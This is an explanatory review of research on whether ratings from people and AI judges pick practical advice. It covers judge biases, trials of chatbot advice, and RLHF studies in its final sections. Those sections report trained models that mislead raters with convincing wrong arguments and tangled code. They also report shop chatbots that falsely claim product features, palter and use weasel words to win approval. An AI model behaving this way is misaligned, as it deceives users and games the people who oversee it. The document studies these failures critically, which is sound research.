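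Adding an invented citation to an answer also had opposite effects, making GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it and every 2026 judge less likely to. The 2026 judges may have been right, since the sources didn't exist and some looked implausible. The result does suggest that inventing a citation, an easy way to sound learned, doesn't work on them.

The study also provides limited evidence about inflated language. GPT-4 Turbo had written the worse answers to be correct but unclear. In one, a longer walk at the zoo becomes "an elongated duration of ambulation". Before any padding, the 2026 judges picked the clearer answer in 94 to 98% of pairs. But some of the unclear answers were slangy rather than pompous, and Lukassen and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately.

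Tone still affects the newer judges. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed 29% to 38% of verdicts. Cheaper judges may be easier to sway. The researchers also tested eight models that return only a probability for each verdict and cost about 1/37 as much. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, a fault that had almost disappeared from the other 2026 judges. Five were also swayed by a note claiming that most people preferred the worse answer.

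Formatting is harder to assess because two studies disagree. When Soumik showed automated judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bold text and lists, four of the five preferred the formatted version in 73 to 97% of 30 pairs. Two human annotators preferred it only 57% of the time, which suggests that the judges exaggerate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, however, paid participants liked structure as much as the reward models did. Soumik's sample of two annotators and 30 pairs is too small to show which group of people is more typical, and neither study measured whether the formatting helped anyone use the answer.

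### Answers that mention the user

An answer can also look useful by referring to the person who asked. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied whether such answers are better. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a generic answer and one personalised using facts about the user. Three people and the same five models compared each pair on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalised answer.

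People's ratings averaged 3.18. All five automated judges gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 for Gemma 4 to 4.02 for Llama 3.3. In 54.6% of cases, people thought the personalised answer was no better than the generic one.

Some of the judges seem to have rewarded answers just for mentioning a personal fact. For example, an answer might begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and continue exactly as it would have for anyone else. Several of the openly available models gave such answers higher scores, while people's ratings hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them down much more than people did. The models that mentioned personal facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward them most as judges.

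For the café, this could mean a reply that begins "As the owner of a small café with two staff" and then recommends a loyalty ecosystem. The reply sounds practical because it repeats the owner's circumstances, but its recommendation isn't based on them. Giving a judge more information about the user might therefore help it detect practical faults, but could also lead it to favor answers that only repeat that information.

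Using several judges wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In another part of the study, Zhang and colleagues asked which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given request. People selected about 20% of the facts, while the models selected 40 to 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 among the models but only 0.30 between the models and people. A panel of these models would therefore often reach a unanimous judgment that differed from people's.

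The human raters in this study, though, judged on behalf of strangers whose past conversations they had read about, and they agreed with one another only moderately. A user who had told a chatbot about their café might value a personalised reply more than these raters did, or find it more intrusive.

### How much of the fault is people's

Whether automated judges exaggerate human tastes depends on the feature. Jargon-heavy answers won 47.5% of comparisons with the reward models of 2025, but would have won only 20.9% if human majorities had decided, so human preferences would account for less than half of jargon's success. Padded answers won 60.1% with the reward models and would have won 33.7% with human majorities, so human preferences would account for a little over half of their success. The reward models favored lists no more than people did. Chat models acting as judges favored flattery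 considerably more than people did.

These shares are calculated as if people and models were independent, but the reward models learned from human choices. Raters had chosen jargon slightly more often in ordinary pairs, though other raters rejected it when it was the only difference. The first raters may have had good reasons that the reward models failed to learn. Developers are partly to blame because they chose training pairs in which jargon and quality were hard to separate, and the repair shows that they can do better.

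The bias toward confident answers, by contrast, starts with human raters. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording made people miss factual errors, and a model that learned those raters' preferences perfectly would have the same bias.

Current judges no longer exaggerate the human taste for length. The 2026 judges resist padding, perhaps too strongly, but they remain sensitive to tone, and some overvalue personal references. None of the 2026 studies collected human votes on jargon or vagueness, the two features on which the older reward models did worst and which best describe the learned café reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues have released their data, so a developer could run a current judge on the same pairs and compare its choices with the existing human votes.

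## Whether highly rated answers work when people act on them

If raters can recognise practical answers, the answers they score highly should also work better when people try them. Checking this is slow, because carrying out an answer can take weeks, while reading one takes minutes. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this most directly, by having researchers carry out project ideas that experts had already scored.

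### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The ideas came from an earlier study in which human researchers and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed small projects on language models. Expert reviewers who didn't know where each proposal came from gave the AI ideas higher scores. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out one idea each. They chose a topic, such as bias or coding, and received a random human or AI idea on it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. On average, they spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the idea.

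The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. When scoring effectiveness, the early reviewers had to guess how well a method would work, while the later reviewers could see the results.

| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
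| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On effectiveness, the AI ideas led the human ones by 1.17 points as proposals and trailed by 0.66 as finished projects. Chance could easily produce a final gap that size between 24 AI projects and 19 human ones, so it isn't statistically significant. But the AI ideas' scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores did, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Si and colleagues add that comparing drops removes differences in quality between ideas. That reduces the noise only if an idea's early and late scores are closely related, and they found that the correlation was weak in most cases. The comparison of drops is therefore probably significant more because the difference is large than because there is less noise.

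The human projects did score significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty when each of the 181 reviews was treated as separate evidence. But each project had four or five reviews, all of the same experiments by the same person, so the reviews aren't independent and the comparison by project is more reliable.

The study therefore shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse. If the early scores had been unrelated to the results, both groups would have ended with about the same scores, and the group that started higher would have fallen further.

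Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One called a project's success "pretty hard to predict" and then described how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that one AI method did little better than prompting a model to be empathetic, and that another needed a lot of computing power. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and unsuitable measures of success, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

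Some AI proposals had gained points for plans that proved impractical. Six of the 24 planned to recruit people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, and an early reviewer of one of them thought this analysis could be a major contribution. The researchers who carried out the six projects used automated judges instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer of the same project complained about the lack of human evaluation. None of the 19 human ideas needed this change. The change explains only a small part of the drop, though, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

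Researchers spent about 20% longer on the human ideas than on the AI ideas, which may have helped the human projects a little. Reviewers saw almost no difference in the quality of the code or in how faithfully the projects followed the proposals. The ideas were also limited to new ways of prompting models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores can't be used to predict how ideas from current models would turn out. They are more informative about the reviewers, who still have to judge proposals by reading them.

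### Whether experts can tell which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts descriptions of pairs of competing methods from published papers, without the results, and asked which method had done better in the experiments. Five researchers in the relevant field judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as about 60%.

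Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. When the more mathematical method in a pair was the one that had failed, experts often chose it. This is direct evidence that experts can take complexity as a sign that a method will work, at least when they have only a description of it.

The descriptions did contain useful information, however. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search for older papers. The model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585, although o3 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance without such training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that much smaller models trained in a similar way reached 77.1%. So readers can miss signs of failure in the text, some of which a judge trained on results can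 detect. This weakens the claim that only use can show what is practical, but the models could learn these signs only because people had already run thousands of experiments.

Experts may also know when they are guessing. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of natural science experiments, experts were right only about 20% of the time. Their accuracy was 80% on questions they considered possible to answer without running the experiment and 5% on those they considered impossible. If raters score only how effective an idea will be, their ratings don't record whether they thought they could predict that.

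Newer models don't always get the higher ratings that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), proposals from six models scored 11 points lower overall than human papers. Execution was the main weakness, especially in proposals that resembled nothing in the human literature. But reviewers suspected AI authorship of 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers, and that suspicion may have lowered the scores. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models tend to combine a prominent technical concept with another one nearby, while human researchers more often make a narrow repair, such as replacing one unreliable component. Such a combination can easily sound like a contribution before anyone has tried to build it.

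Rewriting a proposal can raise its score without any new evidence. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a small model rewrite its own ideas to specify details such as the data, the comparison method and the likely failures. The average score rose from 3.9 to 6.4, but the same model did the scoring and nobody ran an experiment. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and compared the version carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and being able to look up papers didn't prevent this. Some of those ten may have been improvements, but the judge had no results to show it.

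### What a finding of no benefit can mean

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice want a result such as better sleep or higher earnings. Researchers can test such advice in a randomised trial by giving it to one group and not another, then comparing the groups later. Several such trials have found no benefit. Useful advice can also produce that finding, so these trials don't by themselves show that the advice was impressive but impractical.

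Suppose a chatbot suggests a change that would earn any café an extra £400 a month, and that monthly profits typically vary by £1,500 from café to café. If every owner who was given the advice made the change, a trial would need about 220 owners in each group to have a good chance of detecting the benefit. If only a quarter did, the average gain would be £100, and the trial would need about 3,500 in each group. A trial with 300 in each would then probably find no significant effect, even though the advice worked for everyone who tried it.

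A null result is evidence that a chatbot's advice was impractical only if the trial makes other explanations unlikely. The owners might have ignored the advice because it was too hard to follow, which would be a practical fault, or because they were busy that month. The trial might also have measured something that advice rarely changes in the time available, or compared the chatbot with something equally useful, like a good handbook. An average effect of zero can also result from large gains for some people and losses for others.

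### Personal advice from GPT-4o

People who read AI advice on personal problems tend to expect it to work. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited experienced advice-givers, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to compare replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. These raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most upvoted comments, and the models' lead grew when the raters considered long-term benefit. The rankings are predictions, because nobody found out whether any of the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined.

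Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did follow up with participants. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had a representative UK sample of 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, the control group, talked about hobbies and interests.

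Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. In the control group, whose chatbot talked about hobbies but also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04.

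A small sample or a lack of interest in the advice can't easily explain this. People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, and the range rules out an average benefit even half that large. The score was also sensitive to differences in the advice. When GPT-4o had personal details about the user, such as questionnaire answers, well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than when it didn't, and the share of people following the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the details helped the model fit its advice to people's situations. If so, practicality made a small difference, but even the personalised advice did no better than a chat about hobbies.

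The control group limits what the trial can show about the advice itself, because everyone talked to an attentive chatbot that made suggestions. The two kinds of conversation may have helped equally or not at all. The outcome measure, well-being, was also very general. Excellent advice to get a mole checked might have no effect on well-being three weeks later, and few people change careers in that time.

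In half of the trial's advice groups, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to give actionable advice. This had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice or how they felt afterwards, but it was a weak test because the instruction only slightly increased the number of suggestions.

Participants also rated the advice straight after the conversation. Those who said they intended to follow it were more likely to do so, as were those who found it surprising. Ratings of how concrete or valuable the advice was didn't help predict whether they followed it once the researchers accounted for the other ratings. Asking people whether they plan to use an answer may therefore predict use better than asking how concrete or valuable the answer is.

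A trial with a different control group did find a benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) studied 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup. Some had one session with a chatbot that helped them reinterpret what had happened, while the others only filled in surveys. The chatbot group was less distressed a week later, and a smaller difference remained after a month. The researchers measured distress about the breakup, which a conversation on that subject is more likely to change than general well-being. Because the control group didn't talk to anyone, the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's method from the effect of simply talking about the breakup.

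### Advice that people liked and regretted

An answer can be easy to act on and still lead to a result the person didn't want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In some of these conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent these messages later regretted it, including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

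Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. This fits the idea that people reward an answer before they know its consequences. It isn't proof, because Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, not actual harm, and the users who regretted a message may not be the ones who had rated it. Severe cases were also rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

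### Convincing advisers and unchanged donations

If people are asked whether they followed advice, an adviser who recommended what they were going to do anyway will seem to have influenced them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, avoided this problem by recording a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

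People rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations in each case. The AI advisers wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave facts and reasons more often. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

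This doesn't make the AI's advice impractical. People could follow it just by typing a different number, and there was no correct amount to give. Human advice didn't change the donations either, which suggests that most people had already made up their minds. The choice they stated before the conversation strongly predicted their final one.

The advisers also gave people little reason to change. When they suggested an amount, the AI averaged £36.70 and the human advisers £35.90. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When the researchers simply asked the model how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times, so it had apparently adapted to the people it was advising. A person can reasonably find an adviser convincing for confirming a good plan, but the high ratings clearly didn't depend on the adviser improving, or even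 changing, the decision.

### Friendlier messages about food

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a change of style alone. The study used a chatbot that reported on people's food diaries with fixed templates. One group kept the templates. A second group received the same messages reworded by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to make them more varied and engaging. A third received the reworded messages plus counselling from another version of the model. In total, 81 people completed the seven-week study.

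Before the trial, 20 other people compared templates with their reworded versions. They preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time, and most noticed no difference in meaning. In the trial, the new wording didn't bring people significantly closer to their targets for calories or any of five nutrients, and it didn't improve their mood or lead them to use the chatbot more. Of the 18 comparisons Li and colleagues made between groups on diet, one was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

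Impracticality doesn't explain the result of the rewording well, since the two versions contained the same information and were equally easy to follow. More likely, people preferred the style, but style has little effect on what they eat. Even this is uncertain, because a simple comparison of groups this small would reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The chatbot also lost access to the food diaries for a time and often misunderstood its users.

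Participants' complaints are better evidence of a practical fault than the null result. Some found the counselling too generic, and several wanted more concrete suggestions. The counselling model had no access to the food diaries, so it couldn't take into account that someone who asked about snacking usually did it late at night. One participant objected to being told that snacking can "fuel your body", because they thought it might encourage the habit they were trying to break.

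### Medical advice that gets lost in conversation

In a trial led by the University of Oxford, people who could consult a chatbot about medical scenarios made no better decisions than a control group who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The nearly 1,300 participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, from self-care to going to hospital. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reported that the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The models tested were already old by then. They were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

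This null result is more informative than the others. Doctors had decided in advance what a good answer to each scenario was, so better advice could have improved the outcome without anyone having to change a habit. The models also did well on standard tests of medical knowledge, so the failure seems to have happened in the interaction between the models and the people using them.

The researchers describe several ways this happened: participants often didn't know which symptoms to mention, small changes in a question's wording could produce very different answers, and many replies mixed good advice with bad, which people struggled to tell apart. If a user leaves out the decisive symptom, an answer can be sensible given the question and still be wrong for the patient. A reply that lists the right action among several wrong ones is itself impractical, even if a doctor would give it credit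 for including the right one.

Ratings from ordinary users might not reveal these problems. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between three chatbots' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated them all favourably. Ten is a very small group, but their ratings are consistent with the Oxford participants' difficulty in separating good advice from bad. The Oxford participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms, however. A person with a real headache can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to think clearly.

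People with more knowledge may get more from the same kind of help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with help from a model, some of whose answers were wrong. The help made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also trusted some of the model's wrong answers.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. The trial compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two that took people through the steps of preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians found the structured conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, and users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask after them. But users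 answered the survey immediately after the chat, so it can't show whether they asked those questions at the appointment or got better care as a result.

### Business advice in Kenya

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a trial close to the café owner's situation. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, including food sellers, farmers and car wash owners, and followed their sales and profits from May to November 2023. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser anything over WhatsApp, and the rest received an online business guide. The researchers reported that the average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero.

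The average combined very different results for stronger and weaker businesses. Among owners whose businesses had been doing better than most before the trial, those with the AI adviser earned about 15% more than those with the guide. Among owners of weaker businesses, those with the adviser earned nearly 10% less. The abstract of the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that the stronger businesses "may have benefited". The evidence that stronger and weaker businesses responded differently is firmer than the evidence for either percentage.

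Both halves had asked similar questions and received a similar mix of generic suggestions and ideas suited to the particular business, but they chose to act on different suggestions. The weaker owners more often cut their prices or spent more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their businesses. One car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

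The harmful suggestions were simple and easy to carry out. An owner can lower prices in an afternoon without extra staff or training, whereas finding another source of power during blackouts, as one successful owner did, takes money and effort. A rater who asked only whether a small business could carry out the advice might well prefer the price cut, even though it often didn't bring the result the owner wanted. The trendslop study found similarly generic strategy advice, though nobody in that study acted on it.

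A rater who saw only the text would have to give a suggestion the same score for both kinds of business. The researchers propose giving the adviser more information about each business, such as its accounts, so that it can leave out generic advice that doesn't fit. They haven't shown that this would have protected the weaker owners, who also received some tailored ideas but more often passed over them.

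The researchers' accounts of the trial don't include ratings of individual answers, so we can't tell whether owners misjudged the advice because it sounded good. The trial also used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and a current model might ask about margins before recommending a price cut.

### A trial that links ratings to results

Most of these trials compare people who had advice with people who didn't. To find out whether highly rated answers work better, researchers would need to rate each answer before anyone uses it and then track its results. Si and colleagues did this for research ideas and found a weak correlation between early and late scores. But with only 24 AI ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be unlikely to occur by chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

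For cafés, the researchers could collect several replies to each owner's question. The owner, some paid annotators and an automated judge would rate every reply for helpfulness, and would separately predict whether the owner could carry it out and how it would affect profits. An experienced adviser would remove any reply that might seriously harm the business, a risk shown by the losses in Kenya. Each owner would then receive one of the remaining replies at random, because owners who chose ambitious plans for themselves might differ from the others in ways that also affect profits.

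Over the next three months, the researchers would record what the owner tried, where they stopped and why. They would choose the main outcome before the trial began, perhaps profit measured from the till and the accounts. Such records let researchers follow people without relying on their memory. For example, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field trial of a medical chatbot that covered 179 physicians and more than 17,000 patient visits, with prescriptions and other outcomes taken from medical records.

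Two more groups would make a null result easier to interpret. One would receive no reply, and the other would get regular visits from a business consultant, a costly kind of help that has often worked for small firms. The researchers could then tell apart several situations that look the same in an average:

| What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Owners try the advice but lack the staff, money or skill to finish | The advice was impractical |
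| Owners carry it out and profits don't rise, but the consultant's visits do raise profits | The advice was feasible but ineffective |
| Owners never try it, and say they were too busy or forgot | The trial says little about the advice |
| Neither the replies nor the visits change profits | Profit was the wrong measure, or three months was too short |

The main result would be the correlation between a reply's rating and the change in profit that followed. A trial with about 200 owners receiving replies would probably detect a correlation of 0.2. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 800, more than twice as many as received AI advice in Kenya. The researchers could calculate the correlation separately for each kind of rater. If owners' predictions about their own cafés predicted profits but annotators' ratings didn't, the annotators would mainly be missing knowledge of the business.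 If nobody's ratings predicted profits, even with 800 owners, but some replies still worked better than others, votes and scores would be a poor way to choose between them.

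## What happens when models are trained to win approval

If ratings are a poor guide to which replies work, using them to pick among replies a model has already written does limited harm. Training on them can do more, because it makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, scores the new answers and repeats the process many times. A preference that decides only a few votes can then end up shaping most of the model's answers.

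Developers usually limit how far training can move a model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the usual quantity to maximise as

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The second part penalizes making an answer much more likely than it was before training, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training reached the best possible balance and the answers were otherwise equal, a bonus of b for some feature would multiply the odds of that feature appearing by e^(b/β).

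If answers with needless jargon win 54.4% of votes, the jargon earns a reward bonus of about 0.18. If the original model used such jargon in 10% of its answers, that share would rise to 21% with β at 0.2 and to 80% with β at 0.05, even though raters were almost evenly split. Real training may stop well short of these levels, but it moves in the same direction, and reward models can magnify small preferences in their data before that training begins.

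Training can also favour errors that raters miss. Suppose a model can answer only 50 of 100 questions correctly, and on the other 50 it makes 40 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones. Raters reject only the obvious mistakes, so they approve 60 answers, 10 of them wrong. Since subtle mistakes earn approval and obvious ones don't, training makes the subtle ones more common. If training made every mistake subtle, raters would approve all 100 answers, but only 50 would still be correct.

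### Better at convincing, no better at the task

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models that are now long out of date. One read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs, which the researchers could check with an average of 34 tests per problem.

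For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on votes from Arena and another on people's judgements of arguments about reading passages. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

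They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Programming |
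|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. Readers in the middle column ended up with an error rate above 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The raters were as careful as before, but the answers had become harder to judge. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.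 The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters had to rely on their own simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program had passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout let the rater find the mistake.

To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. But approval rose only slightly on one task and fell on the other. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, and its unconvincing explanations left many raters unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone would probably have chosen those trained on the flawed reward, whose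 accuracy had improved less.

The time limits matter to this result because a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so nobody could check an argument against all of it in three minutes. Raters with an hour might have caught most of the errors, but the researchers tried only one limit per task. Still, many paid raters spend less than three minutes on a comparison.

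### A simulated shop

Liang and colleagues studied advice directly, using a shop in which they could calculate whether a customer had been well served. The chatbot sees the details of three products, such as televisions. The customer needs one particular feature and has to ask about it. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the customer, decides what to buy and gives feedback. The researchers score each decision for what they call true utility:

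- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. A third costs $1,010, but the shop's data doesn't include its resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, the $1,860 set 0.77, and the $1,010 set −1.

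To train the chatbot, the researchers had the simulated customer compare conversations with two shops and choose the more satisfying one, before learning whether the purchase was suitable. Satisfaction rose during training, while utility fell. By the end, a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for utility. Since no decision can have a utility below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something without the feature they needed.

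In the television example, the trained chatbot told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The answer was clear, specific and easy to act on, so it would score well on many rubrics for practical advice. Its only fault was a factual error that the customer couldn't detect.

### Four kinds of misleading language

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how the shop chatbots had changed. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. When the data didn't show whether the cheapest product had the required feature, a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B claimed that it did in 21% of cases before training and 85% after. When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. The researchers also asked the model separately what it believed about each product.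 After training, its claims matched those beliefs much less closely, so training seems mainly to have made it less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

They sorted misleading language into four categories. These examples come from chatbots after training:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with little substance. When a customer needed an OLED screen, the chatbot promised "deeper blacks, more vibrant colors" from two televisions whose screen type the data didn't give.
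- Paltering means using true statements to mislead. When a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, the chatbot recommended the cheapest one and praised its bagless design, but left out that the data didn't give its filter type.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Asked which televisions had HDR, a feature the data confirmed for none of them, the chatbot said that two were "likely to have" it.
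- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence. The chatbot said that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, although the data confirmed this for only two.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to check for each category in answers from before and after training. Besides the shop, their tests included BullshitEval, in which assistants recommend products or give expert guidance, and a set of political questions. The table shows how much more often each category appeared after training, apparently in percentage points.

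| Category | Shop | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The much smaller rises outside the shop suggest that most of what the chatbots learned was specific to selling these products.

The labels are open to question. When ten people judged each of 30 answers for each category, they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.03 for weasel words, 0.11 for paltering and 0.18 for the other two, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority on 90% of answers for unverified claims, but only 70% for empty rhetoric and paltering. It matched every time when at least 80% of people agreed, which mainly shows that it could recognise clear cases. In a second study, people agreed with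 the judge about 90% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced them.

The definitions are also a problem, because the judge's instructions list "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, and an honest adviser needs those words when the facts are uncertain. Random labelling errors alone wouldn't produce a rise, since the same judge labelled both sets of answers. But if training also made the chatbots more enthusiastic, and the judge mistook enthusiasm for empty rhetoric, its labels would exaggerate the rise. The false claims about product features are firmer evidence, because they can be checked against the shop's data.

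The researchers also estimated how much each category lowered customers' utility. After training, paltering lowered it the most, by 0.89, compared with 0.49 before. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect, perhaps because these customers needed only one fact, and flowery language did little harm if that fact was right. A café owner who asks how to stop losing money needs a plan, so empty rhetoric could replace the whole answer. The paper's definition of empty rhetoric covers persuasive text that offers no "actionable or factual insight", which fits the learned café reply well.

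### Rating the advice after seeing the result

The main proposal in *RLHS* is to delay the rating. Liang and colleagues call this hindsight simulation, and it adds one step to the ordinary process:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer decides what to buy from each, if anything.
3. The customer learns a simulated outcome, such as that the television isn't 8K.
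4. The customer says which shop gave the better service.

Without the third step, the customer has to rate the service by predicting the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Suppose it persuades a customer that the $1,010 television is 90% likely to have 8K resolution. If a suitable purchase counts as 1 and an unsuitable one as −1, the customer expects a utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and will probably rate the chatbot highly. More persuasive language could raise the customer's estimate above 90% without affecting whether the television has 8K resolution. When customers see the outcome before rating, a false claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers the chatbot's rating.

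Training this way raised the Llama 2 chatbot's average utility from −0.71 to a still-low 0.18 and lowered its satisfaction score from 0.97 to 0.41. Because customers learned only about the product they had bought, the chatbot could still mislead them by leaving out better options. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer bought a suitable machine and never learned about the cheaper one, so the feedback didn't penalise the omission. Similarly, a café owner whose losses shrink after following some advice may never find out that a simpler plan would have worked better.

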